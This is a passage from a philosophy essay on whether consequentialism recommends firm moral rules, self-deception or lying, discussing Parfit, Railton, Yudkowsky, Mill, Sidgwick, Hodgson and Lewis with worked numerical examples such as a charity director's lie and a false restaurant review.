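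FTX doesn't show that this complaint is wrong, because one notorious case can't show how often people who secretly break a rule are right. FTX became famous because it ended in disaster, while people who secretly break a rule and do some good seldom appear in court. But the case does illustrate why a rule against fraud should be especially firm. The person who breaks it usually profits, the victims can't object because they don't know, and the money may be gone before anyone finds out.

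The phrase is most useful when the person using it explains what the calculation left out. Bankman-Fried's critics can mention the chance of discovery, the customers who lost their savings and the damage to the causes he supported. The campaigner's critics can point out that readers who learn what he really thinks may stop believing his warnings about extinction. Critics who can't name a missing effect may still have good reason to distrust someone's judgement, but they should offer evidence of how often people in that position are wrong.

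## Whether consequentialism recommends deceiving oneself

A woman who keeps her promises only because she distrusts her own judgement has to remember that distrust whenever she sees what looks like a good reason to break one. Someone who believes that breaking a promise is wrong in itself is less tempted, because she doesn't think good results would excuse her, so she will probably keep more of her promises. Act utilitarians think her belief is false, since they judge each broken promise by its results. But if people who hold the belief bring about more well-being than people who reject it, act utilitarianism seems to imply that people should try to hold it.

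Much of what makes a rule effective doesn't require a false belief. A surgeon may put her patient's children out of her mind while she operates, because thinking about them would make her hands shake. A man who has decided never to drive after drinking doesn't reopen the question at every party, though he can still say why he made the rule and what would change his mind. Both know the truth. A woman who follows a rule against breaking promises deceives herself only if she has good reason to think that breaking them isn't wrong in itself, but gets herself to believe that it is, because that belief is useful.

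As Eggleston pointed out, someone with a firm rule may also value promise-keeping for its own sake, though act utilitarianism treats it only as a means. This isn't self-deception either, because valuing something is different from believing that it makes acts right. A football supporter can care about his team's winning for its own sake without believing that the world is better when it wins.

### Parfit on motives with bad effects

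Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well when they try to achieve them. He thought consequentialism was probably self-defeating in this way. He imagined a world of "pure do-gooders", who are always disposed to do whatever has the best results. They would seldom act on the desires that most happiness comes from, such as love for particular people and the wish to do their work well, even if they never miscalculated. They would also miscalculate, since someone who wants another person dead, for example, easily comes to believe that the death would be for the best. Parfit therefore thought people should have a strong disposition not to kill, which gives way only when killing seems very much better.

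A pure do-gooder always tries to do whatever has the best results. Parfit denied that consequentialism would be refuted if being such a person had bad results. The theory applies to motives as well as acts, so it implies that people should have whichever motives lead to the best results. If being a pure do-gooder has bad results, a consequentialist should try not to be one.

Parfit's main example is Clare, a consequentialist who loves her child. She can give the child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one, and she chooses her child. She believes this act is wrong. But she also believes it would be wrong to rid herself of her love, because parents who love their children do more good overall than parents who don't. He calls her act "blameless wrongdoing".

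Parfit argues that Clare can really think she is acting wrongly even if she feels no remorse. He gives a more extreme case, in which she saves her child and lets several strangers die. She would readily admit that their deaths were the worse outcome, and on her theory this makes her act wrong. She feels no remorse because her love for her child couldn't switch off whenever strangers were in greater danger.

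Clare knows that one of her motives sometimes leads her to do the wrong thing. A woman strongly attached to keeping her word could be in the same position. She would occasionally keep a promise she ought to break, and could admit this without giving up the attachment.

### Railton's alternative

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) described how someone might live like this. A tennis player is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach advises him to think less about winning and devote himself to the game. He learns to enjoy playing for its own sake and starts to win more often. He would have given up the new approach if it hadn't worked, and he doesn't have to hide from himself that he wants to win.

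Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" treats morality in the same way. He wants to live the life that does the most good, but he doesn't assume that calculating consequences is the way to do it. Juan, for example, looks after his wife Linda because he loves her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have close relationships, and that those who try to save it alone tend to burn out. He adds that he can't always put his family first. He rarely thinks about morality when he does something for Linda, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

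Railton also gives examples of people who do better by not thinking about results at the time. A timid employee knows that if he deliberates about asking for a raise, he will lose his nerve. A tightrope walker shouldn't reflect on how valuable her concentration is. Both can know exactly why they avoid these thoughts.

In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that this doesn't save friendship. They think the problem lies in the conditions governing the relationship as well as in what the consequentialist thinks or aims at. Even if Juan never calculates, he would give up the relationship if it stopped being for the best. Railton answers that nearly all commitments have conditions. A man can be committed to both his wife and his child for their own sakes, though he can't put both first if they need him at once.

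Whether or not this objection works for friendship, it has little force against rules about promises. Most people would not feel betrayed to learn that a friend's promise to help them move house would no longer hold if keeping it would cause serious harm.

Some utilitarians think Juan doesn't need a separate motive. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter on utilitarianism.net, describes one strategy of treating concern for particular people as part of the utilitarian's concern for everyone. On this view, Juan's love for Linda is already part of what utilitarianism requires of him.

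A person who predicts consequences badly may not notice that his habits are doing harm, so he may keep some that he should drop. But he can still learn. If Linda tells Juan that he is neglecting his brother, for example, Juan has a reason to listen.

### Theories that imply they should not be believed

Railton admitted that his solution might not always be enough. The happiest people may be those who would reject even Railton's sophisticated way of pursuing happiness. If so, someone who cared only about his own happiness would have a reason to stop believing that only his happiness mattered.

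Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it tells people to believe some other theory instead. For example, if everyone believed that stealing was wrong in itself and felt remorse after doing it, the results might be good. Consequentialism would then imply that people should try to believe this, even if it was false.

Railton imagines an all-knowing demon that punishes humanity to the extent that people don't follow Kant's moral theory. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. The demon's threats would make it useful to believe Kant's theory, but they would be no evidence that the theory is true.

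It is hard to acquire a belief because holding it would have good effects. Parfit imagines a man who learns he is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. If he remembered the hypnotist, he would know that he had no reason to believe he was healthy, so the hypnotist must also make him forget the visit. If a whole society changed its moral beliefs in this way, it would have to hide the process from future historians.

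Parfit saw a danger in self-deception. If a society hypnotised itself into believing whichever moral code had the best results, that code might make nuclear war more likely a century later. People would by then believe the code simply because it seemed true, so they would have no reason to check whether it still did good. Parfit therefore doubted that consequentialism would ever imply that everybody should stop believing it. He thought a few people might have to keep believing it, which raises the separate question of whether it is right to hide a moral theory from others.

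### The robber and the drug

It can be rational to damage one's own thinking. Parfit takes an example from *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens a safe full of gold. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man opens the safe, the robber will probably kill the whole family so that nobody can identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber will probably shoot a child to show that he is serious.

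The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling about the room, asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only run away.

Taking the drug was rational, although what the man did under its influence was not. The example shows that a consequentialist can't rule out self-deception on principle, since a drug that gave him a useful false belief might have worked just as well. But his choice was unusually easy to assess, because he knew the danger before he drank, the effects would soon wear off, and without a gun he was unlikely to do much harm in the meantime.

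### Yudkowsky's argument against choosing to be biased

Yudkowsky argued in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* that nobody can rationally choose to hold whichever false beliefs will make them happiest. To compare a false belief with a true one, a person needs an accurate picture of the world in which he would hold them. If he chooses the false belief, he must then forget that picture and also forget that he forgot it.

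His example is a driver who overestimates his own skill. The driver worries less than other people and doesn't wear a seat belt. Whether worrying less is worth the risk of a crash depends on how well he really drives. He can't tell how much danger he is in without finding that out, and once he does, he is no longer overconfident.

Yudkowsky also wrote that people can't make themselves believe something by willing it. He partly withdrew this in *Don't Believe You'll Self-Deceive* (2009), where he admitted that he had been trying "to instill a self-fulfilling prophecy". He hoped that people who thought they couldn't fool themselves would be worse at doing so. One reader replied that Yudkowsky seemed to be deceiving himself about his inability to deceive himself. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only deliberate self-deception, and the reader objected that deliberateness comes in degrees.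 The reader was right, because a man who wants to believe that he is healthy can put off seeing a doctor and spend his time with friends who tell him he looks well, without telling himself why.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky accepted that some beliefs tend to become true when people hold them. For example, someone may refuse a biscuit because he believes he has the willpower to refuse it. If he has good reason to expect that the belief will make itself true, he isn't deceiving himself. Similarly, the woman who wants to keep her promises can believe "I am a person who keeps her word". This may strengthen her rule as much as believing "breaking promises is wrong in itself", and it becomes true if it leads her to keep her promises.

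Yudkowsky also argues, in *Ethical Injunctions*, that nobody can foresee what harm a false belief will do. Someone who takes comfort in religion may find a lump one day and pray instead of going to a doctor. Yudkowsky accepts that many people have been better off with some false belief, just as every lottery draw has a winning ticket. But a person cannot know in advance which false belief will leave them better off.

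He goes too far in suggesting that one disaster is enough to cancel all the good a false belief has done, because that depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose a man's false belief that he is healthy gives him 2 units of comfort a year, and ignoring a curable illness would lose him 1,000. If the chance of this is 1 per cent a year, the belief loses him 10 units a year on average, five times what it gains him. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it loses him only 1 unit and is worth having. But he can't find out which chance is his without looking into his health, and he would lose the belief if he looked.

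### Letting somebody else choose

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the same person chooses the belief and holds it, at the same time and without outside help.

Sometimes another person chooses the false belief. A coach could falsely tell a nervous tennis player that her opponent has a sore shoulder. He knows it is false, so he can weigh the risk, and he can tell her the truth after the match. Yudkowsky's point about needing to know the truth first doesn't apply to him. But he is lying to her, which has drawbacks of its own, and he may be wrong about what will help her play.

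A person can also choose in advance to deceive himself. The man who drank the drug and the man who hired the hypnotist both knew the truth when they acted, so the argument that they couldn't have compared the results fails. Whether they chose well depends on how far ahead they had to predict.

Another of Parfit's examples shows what can happen when such a belief lasts. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has turned himself into someone who always carries out his threats. He makes the other his slave by threatening to explode a bomb that would destroy the island. The slave escapes by making himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats, so the master has nothing to gain by threatening him. One day the master forgets this and threatens to explode the bomb unless the slave hands over a coconut. The slave refuses because of his new belief, and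 the bomb kills them both.

Acquiring the belief was a reasonable gamble, because the slave's life was wretched and the risk was small. Parfit argues that refusing to give up the coconut was still irrational, so a belief can be worth acquiring even if it isn't a good guide to what to do. David Gauthier, who argued that people must act morally to act rationally, was not convinced, and Parfit argued the point again in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001).

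The best way around Yudkowsky's argument is to use statistics. Suppose a survey of 10,000 drivers found that those who overrated their skill were happier and crashed no more often than the rest. A driver could then conclude, without learning how well he drives, that overconfidence would probably be good for him. He would be relying on pooled records, as Hare did about seat belts. Psychologists have collected a lot of evidence of roughly this kind.

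### Evidence on positive illusions

Clinical psychologists long thought that mentally healthy people see themselves accurately. In 1988 Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that unrealistically positive views of oneself are good for people, and hundreds of studies followed. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 299 samples with 126,916 people. It uses "self-enhancement" to mean the tendency to hold unrealistically positive views of oneself.

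The most direct measure compares what people believe about themselves with an outside standard, such as their opinion of their own intelligence with their IQ score. Most studies used looser measures, including questionnaires about narcissism. The table gives the main results as correlations, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

| Self-enhancement and ... | Correlation | Studies |
|---|---|---|
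| People's own reports of their well-being | 0.18 | 237 |
| The same, using only measures with an outside standard | 0.20 | 25 |
| Other people's ratings of their well-being | 0.12 | 29 |
| Later well-being, allowing for earlier well-being (a regression coefficient) | 0.14 | 10 |
| How favourably strangers rate them | 0.11 | 22 |
| How favourably people who have met them before rate them | −0.04 | 30 |

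These effects are small. If both traits are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.18 means that someone in the upper half for self-enhancement has about a 56 per cent chance of being in the upper half for well-being, instead of 50 per cent.

Dufner and colleagues had a good reason to leave three studies, which found a correlation of −0.17, out of the figure for other people's ratings. These studies measured self-enhancement by subtracting other people's ratings of a person from his own, and they also had other people rate how well adjusted he was. People would tend to give someone who made a bad impression low ratings on both measures, so he would appear to be a poorly adjusted self-enhancer even if he was neither.

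The blog Replication Index objects that the clearly positive results come from studies in which people rated their own well-being. Someone who exaggerates his intelligence may also exaggerate his happiness. The blog also discusses a study by Taylor in which self-enhancement did not correlate significantly with peers' ratings of mental health. The correlation of 0.12 across 29 studies partly answers this objection, although the raters may have relied partly on how happy a person claims to be.

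It is also unclear whether the error itself does any good. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, described earlier findings as mixed and even contradictory, and used data on 2,823 people to test six rival hypotheses. The question is difficult because a favourable opinion of oneself may be accurate. Suppose two women think they have an IQ of 120, but one of them has a true score of 100. If they are equally happy, thinking well of oneself may be good for people, but being mistaken adds nothing. Someone with real strengths could then get the same benefit by paying more attention to them.

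The evidence also doesn't show that a person who set out to inflate her opinion of herself would become happier. The ten studies that followed people over time suggest that self-enhancement comes before some of the improvement in well-being. But *Self-enhancement and physical health* (Sedikides, 2022) cites a finding that the connection between self-enhancement and psychological health is partly heritable. Some people may be born with a temperament that makes them both cheerful and boastful, in which case others wouldn't become more cheerful by boasting.

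A consequentialist also has to count the effects on other people. Dufner and colleagues found that people who exaggerated their competence or dominance came across as slightly less warm and trustworthy, with a correlation of −0.10 across 24 studies. People who overrated themselves made a good impression on strangers, but those who had met them before rated them no better than anyone else.

These studies concern people's opinions of themselves, not their moral beliefs. No participant adopted a false belief about promises to keep more promises. The results might slightly encourage a driver or a job applicant, but they give the woman who distrusts her judgement hardly any reason to expect a false moral belief to help her.

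### What a poor predictor should do

A person deciding whether to acquire a lasting false belief has to predict how it will affect everything she does while she holds it. This is usually harder than predicting the results of breaking one promise. Someone who predicts badly therefore has more reason to distrust her plan to deceive herself than to distrust an ordinary decision. She also has a motive to approve the plan, because the false beliefs people consider adopting tend to be pleasant or convenient.

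Adopting a firm rule is much less demanding than deceiving oneself, since a person who predicts consequences badly only has to judge her own reliability. She can also change the rule if she turns out to be wrong, whereas a false belief is harder to correct because she no longer knows why she adopted it.

The false belief does have one advantage, since someone who knows that her rule is only a tool may give in to temptation more often. Suppose the woman with a thousand promises and equal stakes adopts a firm rule but still acts on a quarter of her suspicions. She loses about 20 units. If she had believed that breaking promises was wrong in itself and had kept them all, she would have lost nothing.

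But her circumstances may change so that a justified breach gains ten times what an unjustified one loses. If she remembers why she has the rule, she can notice this and start breaking promises when the evidence for doing so is very strong, which gains 95 units. If she has the false belief, she still keeps every promise and gains nothing. The false belief is therefore worse on average if the chance of such a change is above about 18 per cent, or about 27 per cent if she would notice the change only half the time.

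The figures are invented, and the false belief would produce better results if she gave in to every temptation and the world never changed. But she can usually reduce her lapses in other ways, by telling her friends about the rule or naming an adviser, and still be able to find out that she was wrong.

Poor prediction is therefore a better reason to adopt a firm rule against self-deception than to deceive oneself. The rule should allow exceptions for emergencies like the robbery, when the danger is plain and the false belief will soon wear off. If she wants a false belief that lasts, she should at least ask someone who doesn't share it to watch how it affects her and tell her the truth if it goes badly.

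## Whether consequentialism recommends lying to others

A consequentialist who decides not to deceive herself may still ask whether she should deceive others. Act utilitarianism judges a lie by its results, like any other act. A lie is therefore right whenever no alternative would have better results, and if it would do more good than any alternative, telling the truth is wrong.

Instead of lying or telling the truth, a person could say nothing, change the subject or say that she would rather not answer. A lie may have better results than the truth and still be wrong, because keeping quiet would have had better results than either.

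### What a lie is worth

Suppose a woman who runs a small charity tells its main donor that a failing project is going well. He keeps giving, which does 10 units of good. If he finds out, he and other donors stop, which does 100 units of harm. With a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the lie has an expected value of 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +5. With a 15 per cent chance, its value is 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −5. The lie is worth telling only if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. She therefore has to distinguish a very small risk from a fairly small one, which Tetlock's experts did badly.

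She may not learn much from experience either, because people who catch her lying often say nothing and stop trusting her. If people discover 15 per cent of her lies but tell her about only a third of those, she will hear about 5 per cent. She will conclude from her own record that lies like this one do good on average, when in fact they do harm.

The first lie may also need more lies to protect it. The donor may ask for figures and then want to talk to the project's manager. Suppose each lie has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing her. If she needs two lies in all, the chance of discovery is 9.75 per cent and the deception is worth only 0.25 units. If she needs three, the chance is about 14 per cent and the deception is worth −4.3. She can't judge the first lie correctly without foreseeing how many questions the donor will ask.

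Once she has told the first lie, deciding case by case makes it hard to stop. Each time the donor asks a question, she can confess and do 100 units of harm for certain, or lie again with a 5 per cent chance of doing the same harm. Lying again looks far better every time. By the tenth lie, the chance that he has caught her is 40 per cent. If she had followed a firm rule against lying, she would have told the truth at the beginning and lost only 10 units.

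These figures also depend on the lie doing good if nobody finds out. But the donor is paying for a project that doesn't work, and he might have given the money to one that does. She has a motive to overlook this, since the project pays her salary.

### Mill and Sidgwick on truthfulness

Mill thought that people who tell convenient lies overlook most of the harm they do. In *Utilitarianism*, he accepted that a lie may get someone out of a momentary embarrassment, but argued that it also weakens the liar's attachment to the truth and makes people less able to rely on what others tell them. He thought civilisation and happiness depended on this reliance more than on almost anything else, and wrote that someone who lies for convenience harms mankind and "acts the part of one of their worst enemies".

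Mill allowed exceptions to the rule against lying, mainly for keeping information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill. The lie must save somebody, preferably not the liar, from a great evil they don't deserve, and denying the fact must be the only way to hide it. He also wanted people to recognise the exception openly and, if possible, define its limits, so that they wouldn't stretch it. The charity director's lie doesn't meet Mill's conditions, since she could have told the donor that the project was in trouble and asked for his patience.

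Mill's remark about humanity's worst enemies is hard to defend as a calculation of consequences, because one lie hardly changes how much millions of people trust each other. He also wrote that someone who abstains from an act that looks useful should be aware that it belongs to a class of acts that would do harm if people generally practised them. An act utilitarian can answer that her lying won't cause other people to lie.

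In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick asked whether ordinary morality forbids all lying, as Kant thought, and found that it doesn't. Most people would lie to a sick person if the truth might cause a dangerous shock. They tell children stories about matters they think children shouldn't know. They let a barrister say what he has been told to say for his client. And since people may kill to defend themselves, Sidgwick thought it would be strange if they couldn't lie for the same purpose. Once someone admits that some well-meant lies are permissible, he saw no way to decide which ones except by weighing the good each lie does against the damage to people's trust in one another.

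Some people try to avoid the problem by misleading others with true statements. Asked whether the project is going well, the charity director might reply that the staff are working very hard. Sidgwick reported that many people think this legitimate for protecting a secret, while others call the distinction between misleading and lying a mere formality. A consequentialist has to side mostly with the second group, because the donor ends up with the same false belief and loses the same money. The misleading answer may do a little less harm if the donor finds out, but it may tempt the director to mislead people more often.

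An old argument for an absolute rule against lying is that if everyone knew lies were permissible in certain circumstances, nobody would believe anything said in those circumstances, so the lies would be useless. Sidgwick replied that this loss of trust is sometimes good. If everybody expects prying questions to get false answers, people will stop asking them, and secrets will be safer. He also doubted that belief would disappear so easily. Jurors know that a barrister is paid to make his client sound innocent, but a skilful one still persuades them.

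Sidgwick's remaining reply was that an act can be right even if it would be disastrous for everyone to do it. For example, one traveller does no damage to a bridge that a marching army might break. Similarly, if a person knows that others mostly tell the truth, and is sure that her lie won't change this, the harm universal lying would do is no reason for her not to lie. He concluded that the danger to general trust gives utilitarians a strong reason to be truthful, though not a conclusive one.

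Sidgwick distinguished two ways of claiming an exception to the rule against lying. One is to give reasons that apply to everyone in the same position. For example, someone who has voted by secret ballot may lie when a stranger asks how he voted. The stranger has no business knowing, so misleading him does no harm, and if the lie makes people distrust all such answers, that helps to keep ballots secret. Because these reasons apply to every voter, Sidgwick regarded the exception as a new and more detailed rule, which a utilitarian should want everyone to follow.

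The other way is to claim an exception that one would not want others to claim. The traveller on the bridge does this, and so does anyone who says that her lie is harmless because most people are honest. Sidgwick couldn't show that this reasoning was always wrong, but he thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure enough to rely on it. He compared lying with celibacy, which would be catastrophic if everyone practised it. People can still openly agree that anyone may stay celibate, because most will want to marry anyway. But most people avoid lying because they believe it is wrong, and openly agreeing that anyone may lie when it suits them would destroy that belief. A private exception for lying therefore depends on other people not accepting it, which led Sidgwick to ask whether secrecy can make an act right.

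The charity director can use this distinction to check herself. If she would be happy for every charity to tell donors that failing projects are going well, she is proposing a new rule. Otherwise, she is relying on other charities' honesty to make her lie work, and she needs strong evidence that it will remain an exception.

### Could perfect utilitarians believe each other?

Sidgwick thought that these difficulties would vanish in a community of enlightened utilitarians. D. H. Hodgson, an Australian lawyer, argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that such a community would face a worse problem. He imagined a society in which everyone always does whatever has the best results, reasons well, and knows that everyone else does the same. He concluded that its members could not rely on anything they told each other.

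Piper (1978) sets out the reasoning in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*. Suppose Ann asks Ben whether there is a late train on Monday, and Ben knows that there is. He will tell her the truth only if this has the best results, which it will only if she believes him. Ann knows this, so she has reason to believe him only if she thinks he expects her to. But he has no reason to expect it until she has a reason to believe him, so neither can have a reason before the other does. Promises raise the same problem. A promised act does more good than the same act unpromised only if somebody is counting on it, and nobody will count on it without a reason to think it does more good.

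The table shows why Ben's wish to help Ann doesn't settle what he should say.

| | Ann believes Ben | Ann assumes the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Ben tells the truth | She catches the train | She misses it |
| Ben lies | She misses it | She catches the train |

Ann gets home equally well whether Ben tells the truth and she believes him or he lies and she believes the opposite. Utilitarianism requires one of these combinations but doesn't determine which.

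Peter Singer replied in 1972 that there is only one way to tell the truth and there are usually many ways to lie. Peped's *Summary* (2015), a teaching guide, explains and criticises this argument. Suppose Ann asks Ben which of ten platforms her train leaves from, and there is an even chance that she will believe his answer. If he tells the truth, she has a 50 per cent chance of finding the train. If he names a wrong platform, she can find it only by disbelieving him and then guessing correctly among the other nine, a chance of about 6 per cent. So he should tell the truth. But Peped points out that this argument doesn't help when a question has only two possible answers, such as whether there is a late train at all.

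David Lewis gave a more general reply the same year, in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness*. He imagined two perfect utilitarians in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one, who will do good only if they press the same colour. One can send the other a message. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Lewis thought Hodgson had tacitly assumed that these people know only what is in his description of them. They may also expect each other to be truthful whenever it is best for the listener to have true beliefs. If they share this expectation, each has a good utilitarian reason to be truthful, because the other will act on what she hears. The expectation is consistent with their being perfect utilitarians, since it leads both to do what is best.

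Even a weak expectation that Ben will be believed is enough to make him tell the truth. Suppose there is a 51 per cent chance that Ann will believe what he says and a 49 per cent chance that she will assume the opposite. Telling the truth is then slightly more likely than lying to give her a true belief, so Ben will tell the truth. Ann can work this out, so she will believe him every time. If the chance of her believing him were 49 per cent, the same reasoning would lead him to say "no" whenever he meant "yes", and she would still understand him.

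Lewis thought this argument against utilitarianism failed, but he was not defending the theory. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes his view that consequentialism is "all wrong as everyday ethics".

Piper objects that Lewis assumes what he has to prove. Hodgson wanted to know how people who reason only from utility could come to expect the truth from each other, and Lewis begins with people who already expect it. John Rawls suggested to her that they might remember the habit of truthfulness from the society they lived in before they became utilitarians. Piper, in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, replies that the habit did good in the old society partly because most people there weren't utilitarians. Once everyone has converted and knows that everyone else has, they must put their old expectations aside until they find out which acts are now best, but they can't find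 this out without some expectations.

Piper asks for too much in his reply. Ann and Ben only need their expectation to be the one that both will think of, and they don't have to derive it from utilitarianism. On the morning after the conversion, everybody remembers that "yes" meant yes the day before, and no other way of talking stands out. People often solve similar problems. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, describes two people in 1910 who have agreed to meet off the 12.05 from Leicester and then realise that two trains from Leicester reach different London stations at that time. Neither station is better, but both people may pick the one on the busier line because it is the obvious choice, and so they meet.

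Lewis is therefore right that perfect utilitarians with any shared history could believe each other. Hodgson is right about a narrower point, that act utilitarians can each act correctly and still do worse together than they could have. Sugden illustrates this with two footballers. One can pass left or right, and the other has to run left or right at the same moment. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, 11 per cent if both go right, and none otherwise. Each should go right only if he thinks there is more than about a 48 per cent chance that the other will. If each expects the other to go left, both will go left, and neither does anything wrong by act utilitarianism. A rule chosen for both of them would be to go right. Similarly, a group of utilitarians who came to distrust each other might stay that way without anyone making a mistake. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our "Best"?*,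 argues more generally that people who think about their options together can reach better outcomes than strict act utilitarians can.

Their promises would also be weaker than promises are now. Singer treated a promise as a truthful statement that the speaker intends to do something and expects doing it to be for the best, given that the listener will rely on the statement. Peped doubts that this is as useful as an ordinary promise, because it is closer to a forecast. Ann could believe it and still reasonably make other arrangements.

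### Being known to make no exceptions

A person can also gain from keeping a rule because others know in advance that she will keep it. Yudkowsky thought that a priest shouldn't report even a serial killer who confesses and plans to kill again. The killer came only because priests never repeat what they hear in confession, and if priests did repeat it, this one would have had no chance to talk him out of killing again. A New York court reasoned in much the same way in *People v. Phillips* (1813), quoted in *confessions at law* (2010), that the "sinner will not confess" if the priest can't keep the confession secret.

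Suppose 100 people planning serious crimes would confess to a priest who never reports anyone, and he persuades 10 of them to give up their plans. Another priest reports every such plan to the police, who always prevent the crime. If only 5 people confess to him, he prevents 5 crimes, half as many as the first priest. Yet once someone has confessed, reporting the plan is certain to prevent the crime, while persuasion has only a 10 per cent chance of doing so. A priest who judges each confession on its own will therefore report every one, and few people will confess to him.

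A priest who predicts consequences perfectly and always does the act with the best results can still achieve less than a priest who would never report anyone. He will count the future confessions he would lose if people heard that he had gone to the police. But if he is about to retire, or can tip off the police without anyone finding out, he loses no future confessions by reporting this one. He also keeps the benefit of having been trusted, because that came from what people expected of him before they confessed. People who know that he thinks this way will stay away from the start.

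The argument works only if people can tell what the priest would do and enough of them would stay away from a priest who makes exceptions. If they can't tell, a priest who merely looks discreet will hear just as many confessions, and can report them all. The Catholic Church makes its priests easier to trust by punishing those who break the seal of confession. If more than 10 of the 100 people in the example still came to a priest who makes exceptions, reporting them would prevent more crimes. The New York court was probably too sure that nobody would come. People still go to therapists in much of the United States, even though therapists there may or must warn the police if a patient seriously threatens to kill someone.

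The same reasoning applies to lying when a great deal is at stake. A police negotiator tells an armed man that nobody will shoot if he lets his hostages go and walks out. He may come out if he knows that she never lies, but if he knows that she would lie only to save lives, he won't believe her, because lives are at stake now. Her willingness to lie in an emergency makes her less useful in one, even if she has never told a lie and judges every emergency correctly.

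Never lying also has a drawback, because someone known to answer truthfully or not at all can give away a secret by refusing to answer. She can partly avoid this by refusing to answer whole classes of questions, whatever the answers would be. A voter who never tells anyone how he voted reveals nothing by refusing to tell a particular person, so he can keep his vote secret without telling the lie that Sidgwick would permit.

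### The murderer at the door and the false review

In the most famous example of a justified lie, a murderer comes to a woman's door and asks where his victim is. The victim is hiding in her cellar. Kant held that she mustn't lie. He pointed out that the victim might have slipped out without her noticing. If she then says he has gone, the murderer may leave and run into him in the street.

This could happen, but she has good reason to think it won't. Suppose she believes there is a 90 per cent chance that the murderer will kill his intended victim if she tells the truth, and a 30 per cent chance if she lies. Even if she is badly wrong about both figures, and they are really 60 and 50, she should still lie. By contrast, the charity director's lie became harmful when she misjudged a single risk by ten percentage points.

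A rule against lying that allows no exceptions would do little good here. A reputation for honesty helps a priest because it brings him people who would otherwise stay away, but a householder doesn't want murderers coming to her for reliable directions. If all murderers came to expect lies, they would lose a source of information, and Sidgwick thought no one should regret that. If this murderer doesn't believe her, he may search the house, but he would probably have done so if she had said nothing. Moore's worry about setting a bad example hardly applies, since people who hear the story will learn only that she lies to murderers.

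She also has nothing to gain for herself and may be putting herself in danger, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain her judgement. The lie meets all of Mill's conditions, provided that silence would give the victim away. And she would be glad for everyone in her position to lie, so she is following what Sidgwick would call a better rule, which she could have adopted years before anyone came to the door.

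Suppose a vegan has a bad meal at a vegan restaurant. He worries that an honest review will send people to restaurants that serve meat, so he gives the vegan restaurant five stars. He is trying to prevent real animal suffering, and the lie seems very small.

But he is relying on a long chain of guesses about strangers. Some people who don't usually eat vegan food will go because of the high rating, dislike the meal and decide that even the best vegan food is terrible. Good vegan restaurants will find it harder to stand out, and bad ones will have less reason to improve. Anyone who notices that vegans inflate their reviews may wonder whether they also exaggerate about health. Suppose the review brings in 20 diners, each vegan meal does 1 unit of good, and putting off someone who might have become a regular vegan customer does 10 units of harm. If the meal puts off one of the 20, the review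 does 10 units of net good. If it puts off three, the review does 10 units of net harm. He has no way of knowing, before or after he posts the review, which is closer to the truth.

Readers of reviews, unlike the murderer, are entitled to honesty and use reviews to make harmless plans. Like FTX's customers, they can't object because they don't know that anyone has misled them. A reviewer who lies for a good cause wants his side to do well, which makes it easy for him to believe that the lie will help. He is in no hurry, so he could ask somebody who doesn't share his cause. He also can't want everyone in his position to do the same, because his lie works only while most other reviewers are honest. There are many good causes, and if all their supporters posted false reviews, nobody would read reviews.

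He also has an easy alternative, which is to post nothing. If vegans review only the restaurants they like, the ratings will still mislead people, much as Sidgwick's careful speaker does when he hides a fact without denying it. But one missing review does little damage, and the reviewer won't need to invent anything if a friend asks what he ate.

A firm rule against lying is therefore much more plausible for someone writing a review than for someone answering a murderer at the door. The reviewer's reasons for lying are the kind that people most often get wrong, and the rule protects the honesty of reviews, which many others rely on. The woman at the door can see the danger for herself, and nobody she would want to help depends on her telling murderers the truth.

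Mill and Sidgwick were both willing to allow lying to a dangerously ill patient, but this lie is closer to the false review than they thought. The doctor may sincerely fear that the truth would harm the patient. But she also escapes a painful conversation, and she may need the nurses and the family to keep lying for weeks. The patient may have a will to write or a brother to make peace with, and he can't decide what to do with his remaining time if he doesn't know how little he has. And if people know that doctors lie to the dying, a doctor who truthfully tells a frightened patient that he will recover can no longer reassure him.

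## Keeping the moral theory itself secret

Sidgwick saw that a private exception to the rule against lying works only while most people reject the exception. Near the end of *The Methods of Ethics*, he accepted more generally that secrecy can make an act right. Philosophers call this view esoteric morality. It also applies to moral doctrines, which a utilitarian may have to hide from most people.

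Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints Sidgwick's main passage on this. Sidgwick thought a community of enlightened utilitarians would let some people break ordinary rules, either because their circumstances were unusual or because they had "exceptional qualities of intellect, temperament, or character". But no utilitarian lives in such a community. If a utilitarian taught these exceptions openly, people without the exceptional qualities might claim the exceptions too, and the damage to ordinary morality might outweigh the benefit of a better rule.

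Sidgwick therefore thought it could be right to do something and recommend it to a friend even if it would be wrong to advocate it in public. It could also be right to teach one group of people something it would be wrong to teach another. An act that would be wrong if done openly could be right if kept fairly secret. If someone could expect perfect secrecy, it could even be right for them to do something they shouldn't recommend to anyone.

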